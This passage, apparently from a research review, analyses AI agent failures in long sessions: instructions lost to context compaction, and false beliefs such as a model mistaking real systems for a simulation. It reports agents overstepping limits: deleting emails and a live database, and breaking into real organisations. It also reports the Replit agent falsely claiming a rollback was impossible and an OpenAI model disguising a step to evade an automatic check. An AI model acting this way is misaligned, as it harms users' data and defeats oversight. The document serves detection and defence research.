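Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, linked unsuitable replies to sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two explanations. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Copying a tone is closer to over-compliance than to confusion. Microsoft wrote that the copying took a lot of prompting, so users had at least partly induced it. The post gives no counts, so readers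 cannot tell how many of the replies came from confusion. Microsoft described the replies as unhelpful or wrong in tone, which is a milder failure than helping with a harmful request.

In a second post with the same title, Microsoft announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It also told users to clear the context after each session so that the model would not get confused. A short limit prevents problems in long chats whatever their cause, so its success could not show that confusion caused them.

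Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, said that tags added later let the model tell the different parts of its context apart, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). Before that, the model sometimes mixed up the user's words with its own. This kind of mistake is relevant to safety because, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models refused less often when the markers at the end of the user's turn were missing. Nobody seems to have reported whether the tags changed how often Bing refused.

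Microsoft then raised the limit in steps, to 20 turns per session and, by June 2023, to 30. That September, Search Engine Roundtable quoted Parakhin saying the limit now served mainly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new chat. In April 2024, Microsoft removed the limits for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365 (Microsoft, 2024). The company evidently came to regard long chats as manageable, but it changed other parts of the system over the same period, so the tags may be only part of the reason.

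After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

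Since the weights stay fixed, the influence of safety training on the output must be degrading. OpenAI gave neither a rate nor a cause. This pattern could arise without anyone inducing it if the model drifts away from the assistant persona, complies too readily with a distressed user or neglects earlier messages. OpenAI also runs filters that block unsafe replies, and it acknowledged that these sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. A harmful reply that reaches a user has therefore got past both the model's training and the filters.

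The following month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That figure depends on the grading, and clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

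OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in long single conversations, where safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

These tests used requests that look harmless unless the model connects them with something the user said earlier. A model that loses track of the earlier message could therefore respond unsafely even if its learned tendency to refuse is intact.

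All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. In an update on its mental-health work, OpenAI mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations. It also notes that a court has coordinated cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Evidence from those cases could eventually give outsiders a fuller view of how such conversations develop.

### Instructions lost in summarisation

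A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can read at once. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software around the model replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, that instruction is no longer in the model's input.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described an accidental loss of this kind in OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a user's own accounts. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. She explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent then started deleting emails, and Yue had to shut it down from the computer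 it was running on.

Accounts differ on whether OpenClaw deleted the emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it did, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the deletion as attempted.

The lost instruction also explains only how the deletions began. Willison describes screenshots in which Yue asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. Those messages were new, so the earlier compaction could not have removed them. The software may have held them back until the agent had finished a batch of commands, or the model may have read them and disregarded them.

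*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares an agent's behaviour before and after compaction, which Yue's case does not allow. The agent was given a similar inbox task and an instruction not to act until told. It obeyed before compaction. Afterwards, when the user prompted it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The paper also introduces CONPACT, a larger set of tests that varies the content, wording, position and number of such constraints. On one part of it, the summaries kept at most 28.6% of the constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an average of 17% for the whole set and adds that compaction usually did worse than leaving the context unchanged.

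#### Which instructions disappear

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined repeated compaction in agents with three rules to follow. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules at random, the expected number left after ten would be

3 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

About one rule survived instead, so the risk of losing a rule must fall after the first summary. The number of rules fell from two to one over the next nine compactions, which is a loss of only about 7% of the remaining rules each time. A rule that gets into the first summary apparently has a good chance of being copied into the next.

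In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and exclusions such as "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading the files it is working on, but a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation.

This makes the loss hard to notice. For models with very large context windows, forcing compaction at different lengths barely changed task scores. Saving the full conversation to a file beforehand did not consistently help, perhaps because an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to look for it.

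*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss. It cites evidence that replacing old observations with placeholders solved as many software problems as summarisation did, at lower cost. But the number of problems solved is a poor measure of this loss, since an agent can lose rules and still solve as many problems. A direct test would count the rules an agent still follows under each method.

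*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between compaction deleting a rule from the context and attention dilution, which leaves the rule there. The two can look the same from outside because in both cases an agent stops obeying a rule it used to obey. The paper restored constraints by "pinning" them, which means keeping them out of the summarising step and carrying them forward unchanged.

Stored memories can distort a limit without deleting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "authority collapse", in which a system condensing its memories keeps a claim but drops the conditions on its use. For example, "the client wants a refund, but ask the manager first" might become "the client wants a refund". Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised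 actions.

Compaction doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent should keep its skills and learned refusals, and it can competently do what the lost instruction prohibited. These experiments are therefore good evidence that losing an instruction can defeat a safeguard, but they don't show that confusion makes a model more likely to help with requests it was trained to refuse.

### False beliefs in coding agents

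An agent that still has all its instructions can also do damage if it is wrong about a fact. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed his files. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, he had made a simple request to move them.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It tried to move the files into it one by one and overwrote all but one of them. Moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead, so each file may take the same name and replace the one before. An attempt to undo the moves failed.

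The only source for this case is the user, Gupta, but he also published what he presented as the full record of the session, which is more than most such reports offer. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, his post has since disappeared. The agent's false belief that the folder existed clearly came before the damage, and every later command would have made sense if that belief had been true. The agent did not break any limit, because Gupta had asked it to move the files. Checking that the folder existed would have helped, but better refusal training would not have.

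The same month, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin (not the Lemkin who wrote the 2024 paper on induced hallucination) said that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

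It is much less clear that confusion caused this deletion. The agent's replies to Lemkin stated that it had panicked at empty query results and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. This suggests that it misread the empty results as a fault, but the explanation is the agent's own. In the question quoted by Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had already told the agent that it deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. A language model is likely to respond to such a question with an apology and a motive, whether or not the motive is real.

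After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. This was the falsehood that others could check. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback covering database changes. The hallucination made the damage look permanent, but it cannot have caused the deletion because it came afterwards.

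Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures protect the data whether the agent lost the freeze instruction, misinterpreted the situation or acted against an instruction still in its context.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

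On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggests that the models initially mistook these systems for simulated ones. The evaluators had induced this false belief by accident. The test prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

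The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. Their task was to break into a fictional target, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look. The three models each responded differently to signs that a target was real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it did not stop.
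- Claude Mythos 5 at first reasoned that the step it was considering would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and never revisited that conclusion.
- An unreleased research model concluded late in its run that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 held on to the false belief that it was in a simulation despite contrary evidence. It took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged, probably because its training data ended earlier. It also failed to recognise the genuine certificate authorities that vouched for its internet connections, and treated this as another sign of a simulation. When real systems responded to its actions, it took the responses for scripted parts of the test.

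The model's reasoning also suggests that it could still recognise harm. It judged the action correctly for a real system but was wrong about which kind of system it was dealing with. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, confusion kept the model from recognising the harm in its actual situation, and there is no sign that its ability to refuse had failed.

False belief explains Opus 4.7's conduct less well. Anthropic writes that in two of the four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later in the same post, Anthropic says models continued for this reason in every run where they had recognised the system as real. If the first statement is complete, this reasoning doesn't explain the other two runs.

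Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, although it also says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wants, whatever the model believed. The evidence is still better than in the Replit case, because the models wrote their reasoning while they were acting, not in reply to an accusation. When it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

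The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and different evidence that their targets were real.

### Forgotten limits and limits broken knowingly

An agent may break a rule because it has lost the instruction, or despite still having it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both problems in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods.

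In one case, an automatic check blocked a step the model was attempting. The model disguised the step to get past the check and stated this purpose in its reasoning and its comments to the user, so it clearly had not forgotten the restriction.

Another case is harder to classify. OpenAI had told the model, which was working on a public benchmark, to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions for participants were to post on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way around the technical restrictions that blocked it. It may have lost the Slack instruction or given it less weight than the benchmark's, but it must have registered the restrictions, since it worked to get around them.

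OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. Of these companies, OpenAI came closest to testing the suspected cause by changing it. But it published no figures for this training and made other changes at the same time, so the size of the effect is unknown. Such training should help when a model forgets a restriction, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a model that can state the restriction and is working around it.

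If a model works around an obstacle, that is good evidence that it knows the obstacle is there. The lack of a workaround is only weak evidence that it forgot an instruction, because there may have been nothing to work around. Yue's agent, for example, already had access to her inbox and could delete emails without bypassing any restriction. In such a case, investigators would need to check whether the instruction was still in the model's context just before it acted. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable because the question can put the instruction back into its context.

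### Why the reports cannot give a rate

The Replit agent might have deleted the database in a fresh session too, and nobody reran Gupta's request many times with and without a failed command. The cases therefore don't show how much confusion adds to the ordinary risk.

Publicity also distorts the sample. Suppose agents work through 100,000 sessions and become confused in 20,000 of them. Damage occurs in 0.1% of sessions, whether or not the agent is confused, so 20 damaging sessions involve confusion and 80 do not. If users publicise half of the damaging sessions with confusion, because a strange apology attracts attention, but only 5% of the others, the public would see ten cases with confusion and four without. Confusion would appear in 71% of published failures even though it had no effect on the risk. The public would not see the 19,980 sessions in which a confused agent did no damage.

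Serious cases can go unreported as well. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its disclosure, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which is a better method than waiting for complaints, but it was looking for runs in which a model had reached the internet. A count of confused runs would also have to include those in which the model misunderstood its situation and nothing happened.

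## Detecting and repairing a confused state

Gupta's coding agent was wrong about its folder before it overwrote any files, so a warning at that point could have saved his data. Research on hallucination offers several signals that might serve as such a warning. But most of them come from work on factual questions, and a model can lose track of its task without stating anything false.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

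A model that lacks a fact will often give different answers when asked for it repeatedly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation to try to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy is how widely probability is spread over the possible meanings of an answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same outcome.

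They sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model compare them. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. In the simplest version of the measure, p(c) is the share of answers in group *c*, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the result is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats,

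where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers give zero, even if all of them are wrong.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which helps with unfamiliar subjects, but the step that groups answers by meaning can fail. In one example, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the model looked uncertain although all the answers agreed.

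The main drawback is the need to generate extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces this need with a Bayesian estimate, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) challenges an answer while the model is generating it and measures how hard it is to make the model produce an alternative. For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time by sorting 25 new responses by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

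*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding noise to a model's activations during sampling makes wrong answers easier to detect. Shahani and Scheutz found that noise in the activations also weakens refusals, so a system that used this method would have to avoid showing users the noisy answers.

### Errors that stay the same

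Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. On four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below chance (0.5) because some correct answers vary more than an error the model always repeats.

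Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the same question was repeated, but about as many that stayed consistent. Semantic entropy misses the consistent errors, so the share of errors it misses may grow as models improve.

When a model is confused, its repeated samples could either differ or agree. Ten summaries of a letter's missing sixth paragraph would probably differ, because nothing in the letter determines what they should contain. But if a summary of an agent's work omits the instruction to wait for approval, all ten continuations from that summary will lack the instruction, and the agent may start deleting emails in every one.

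A probe could fill this gap because two answers with the same entropy can still come from different activations. Tan and colleagues trained probes on self-consistent errors and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on questions from the same set and 0.69 to 0.79 on questions from the other set. The training examples need to include answers that someone has marked as wrong, because a probe trained to predict semantic entropy would learn to give self-consistent errors a low score. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this in theory, proving that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to a classical learning problem known to be very hard, but that labelled wrong examples make reliable detection achievable.

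Another model can help too, because models seldom share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on its activations, and combined the scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the second model.

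This raised the AUROC for questions from the same set to between 0.81 and 0.93. Much of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. In a test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ was 0.85 with a 70-billion-parameter second model and 1 with a 72-billion-parameter one. A λ of 1 ignores the original model's activations. A second model could also help detect confusion because it could be given the original instructions without the long conversation in which the original model stopped following them.

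### Probes that run while the model writes

An agent needs a warning before it acts, so a detector that waits for ten complete answers may be too slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model produces it. They collected long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check these details by web search. A probe then learned to estimate the probability that a token belongs to an invented detail:

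p = σ(w · h + b),

where *h* is the token's activation near the end of the network, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little work.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding small trainable parts to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. That version found 72% of the invented details while flagging 10% of the genuine ones. These figures are less certain because the labels are sometimes wrong. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

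Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop answers. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, their software replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for production.

The probe was trained to recognise false claims about the world, not text that contradicts a document the user supplied, and the missing paragraph is closer to the second case. It also did well on mathematical problems, which were not in its training data, so it may detect wrong answers more generally. Whether this extends to a lost instruction is unknown.

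### Factual error, loss of task and harmful intent

A detector for confusion should respond to loss of task, which can occur with or without a factual error or a harmful request.

| Situation | Factual error? | Loss of task? | Harmful intent in the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound summary contains a wrong date | Yes | No | No |
| An agent deletes emails after losing the instruction to wait | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
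| A persuaded model gives accurate harmful help | No | No | Yes |
| A confused model attempts to answer a harmful request | Often | Yes | Yes |

No published study seems to have tested whether a hallucination detector warns of safety failures caused by confusion. "The Consistency Confound" (2025) comes closest. It tested semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector and reported a negative result. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in "Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet", explain that AI systems designed and ran almost all of the 2025 paper's experiments and wrote most of its text. A human reviewer judged the work technically sound but limited in scope, and an AI reviewer objected that its version of semantic entropy differs from the standard one. The result is still easy to understand, because the entropy is zero whether a model refuses every time or complies every time.

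Other researchers have borrowed ideas from hallucination detection to look for harmful intent. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, use the model's activations before it starts to answer to estimate whether a prompt is a jailbreak. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the middle layers to measure how the model's uncertainty about the next token changes over the course of the prompt. Neither method is aimed at a case like Yue's, because her request to sort her inbox was harmless.

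Checking whether a model remembers its task may be easier than checking whether it has a fact right, because the task is already on record. Software could save the user's original instructions, periodically copy the conversation, and ask the model in the copy what its task is and which limits apply. An agent that had lost the instruction to wait would fail this check even if it gave the same wrong answer every time. Asking in a copy keeps the question from influencing the working agent. An agent that answers correctly might still not follow its instructions.

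### False beliefs without internal conflict

Some safety probes look for signs of deception, such as activations that conflict with what the model writes. They may miss a model whose harmful output is consistent with a false belief. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, illustrates this with two small models trained to give openly hostile answers to questions about weight loss. The "liar" gave only the hostile reply, while the "fanatic" first wrote reasoning in which hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the questions.

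In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time. Another probe, applied just before the hostile reply, always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic.

These results come from one artificial task, and the probes were imperfect. The intent probe flagged the original, honest model 33% of the time in the same layers. The later probe did flag the fanatic when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own reasoning with a prewritten version of the same argument, so it may have responded to the wording rather than to belief. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect certain hidden triggers. The proof assumes triggers as unpredictable as certain cryptographic functions, and it is an open question whether trained models ever develop such triggers.

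Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real system while reasoning that it was in a simulation. A search for deception would have found little, because the error was a false belief. A reliable check would have had to compare that belief with the facts, for example by testing whether the machine could reach the internet.

A probe for harm might still work in some of these cases. Haralambiev's analysis of a second pair of models suggests that the fanatic model still represented a question as relevant to safety, but suppressed the features that lead to refusal. This matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The probe would help less with Mythos 5, whose false belief made the action seem harmless.

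### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose that confusion leads to an unsafe act in one exchange out of 10,000, and that a detector catches 80% of these cases but also flags 20% of ordinary exchanges. In a million exchanges there are 100 cases. The detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 199,980 of the other 999,900 exchanges. The share of alarms that are right is

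80 / (80 + 199,980) ≈ 0.04%,

or about one in 2,500. With the 72% detection and 10% false alarms that Obeso and colleagues' probe reached on invented details, the share would still be only about 0.07%.

Two simple ways to improve this are to run the detector only where a mistake would matter, such as just before an irreversible action, and to send each alarm to a slower, more accurate check. The table assumes that 1% of exchanges involve an irreversible action and that half of the cases occur in those exchanges. The follow-up check catches 90% of the cases it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms.

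| Arrangement, per million exchanges | Cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every exchange | 80 | 199,980 | 0.04% |
| Detector on every exchange, with follow-up check | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Detector before irreversible actions only | 40 | 1,990 | 2.0% |
| Detector before irreversible actions, with follow-up check | 36 | 20 | 64% |

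The last arrangement produces few enough alarms for a person to handle but misses almost two-thirds of the cases. The figures are valid only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd text triggers false alarms in both, the follow-up check will remove far fewer of them.

Running the probe first also saves computation, because a probe uses less than sampling does. Sampling ten answers for each of a million exchanges would require ten million answers. If a probe examined every exchange first and flagged 200,060, sampling only those would require about two million.

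The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. With this detector, a system that refused after every alarm would block a fifth of ordinary exchanges, whereas one that only repeated the user's instructions to the model would use some extra computation and add a short delay to those exchanges.

### Training against internal disturbance

Training a model to notice a disturbance does not necessarily help it correct for one. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether a researcher had added a steering vector to their activations. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and raised no false alarms. But across five models, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. Under strong steering, some of the original models had become incoherent, whereas the trained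 ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

The training also had serious side effects. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Gemma also learned to ignore random noise, so it would not report the disturbance that weakened refusals in Shahani and Scheutz's experiments.

Latent adversarial training takes a more direct approach by making the model behave well while its activations are disturbed. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start with a harmful request *x*, a refusal and a harmful answer. In simplified form, each round of training has two steps:

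1. Find a disturbance δ, within a size limit, that minimises −log P(harmful answer | x, δ).
2. Adjust the model's weights to minimise −log P(refusal | x, δ).

The disturbance makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, and the model then learns to refuse despite it. The researchers applied disturbances at four layers spread through the network, and also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

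The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The last column is for latent adversarial training combined with a similar method that disturbs the model's input numbers, so the improvement is not due to one method alone.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that force a harmful opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR (fluent rewording) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
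| GCG (garbled text) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on exam questions (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first three rows show how often attacks succeeded. These rates may be too high, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge marked as successful were not. The method lowered the score on exam questions by 2.5 points and took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

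The result for forced openings is the most encouraging for confused models, because they might also begin an answer with something other than a refusal. But the training used disturbances chosen to produce harmful answers, whereas confusion has no particular target. A second version used disturbances that merely pushed the model away from good behaviour, which seems closer to confusion. It worked about as well as the first against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. Neither version was tested against long padding, repetition or a lost instruction.

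Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, train a small network to correct a model's activations as it runs, without changing the model's weights. During training, they search for changes to the activations that turn refusals into compliance, then teach the network to reverse them. A large penalty discourages the network from altering activations on harmless requests. On three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%, although the network had seen no jailbreaks in training. An earlier steering defence trained on only one family had an average StrongREJECT score of about 32% on the other five.

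This network can only push a model towards refusal. That helps when confusion has made the model less likely to refuse a harmful request, but refusing cannot restore a forgotten instruction. An agent that refuses halfway through moving a user's files may also leave them in disorder. Yona and colleagues' patch for sink neurons is also narrow, since it acts only on an effect of repetition.

Stronger defences can also cause needless refusals that an average compliance rate does not show. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that a defence may accept a harmless request and refuse a nearly identical one. A compliance rate of 99.8% on a general set of harmless requests does not rule this out. To detect it, developers would have to test groups of reworded requests and count how often the model accepts one version and refuses another.

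### Restating instructions and storing them elsewhere

If a model has lost an instruction, the simplest repair is to repeat it. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, which did not test refusals, a final restatement recovered about half of GPT-4o's lost performance. A restatement also comes too late if the agent has already acted.

Software can keep a limit from disappearing by storing it outside the conversation and inserting it unchanged whenever needed, as *Governance Decay* did by pinning constraints during compaction. This preserves the wording but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. When Trehan and Chopra had AI agents carry out long research projects, the agents lost track of earlier decisions, so the researchers put the settings in a file and included a reminder to consult it in every task. The coding agent still sometimes ignored written instructions and fell back on methods that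 were probably common in its training data. The agents' work logs helped at first but became hard to manage as they grew.

### Permission checks outside the model

A permission check works regardless of what the model understands or remembers, because ordinary software compares each action the agent proposes with a stored rule before carrying it out. If Yue's agent had been able to label emails but not delete them, her inbox would have been safe whatever compaction removed. A rule against overwriting would have protected most of Gupta's existing files. Replit introduced a separation between development and live databases that works the same way.

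Such a check limits the damage even when confusion is common. Suppose a confused agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 30% of its runs, and a fault in the check lets 1% of attempts through. Deletions then occur in 0.3% of runs. If greater confusion led the agent to attempt the deletion in every run, the rate would rise to 1%.

The check has to work, however. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, relied on there being no internet access, but nothing enforced this. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address before each run would have exposed the mistake. A model may also keep looking for a way around a block, as OpenAI's internal model did, so the agent must not be able to change the rule or take the same action another way.

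The main drawback is that a simple rule also stops legitimate work. A user who wants to delete 500 emails must either approve the deletion or give the agent more access. If every action needed approval, users would soon tire of the requests and might stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and to make more actions reversible, for example by moving deleted emails to a recoverable folder. The evidence for these measures comes from incidents rather than controlled trials, so the amount of useful work they prevent is unknown.

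Permission checks offer little protection when the harm is in the text itself, such as when a chatbot encourages a distressed user to withdraw from other people. The system can start a new session, as Microsoft's turn limits forced Bing users to do, but this discards what the user said earlier, which may include the only sign that they are at risk. A safer version would copy the user's earlier messages word for word into the new session and have a separate model read them alongside each draft reply.
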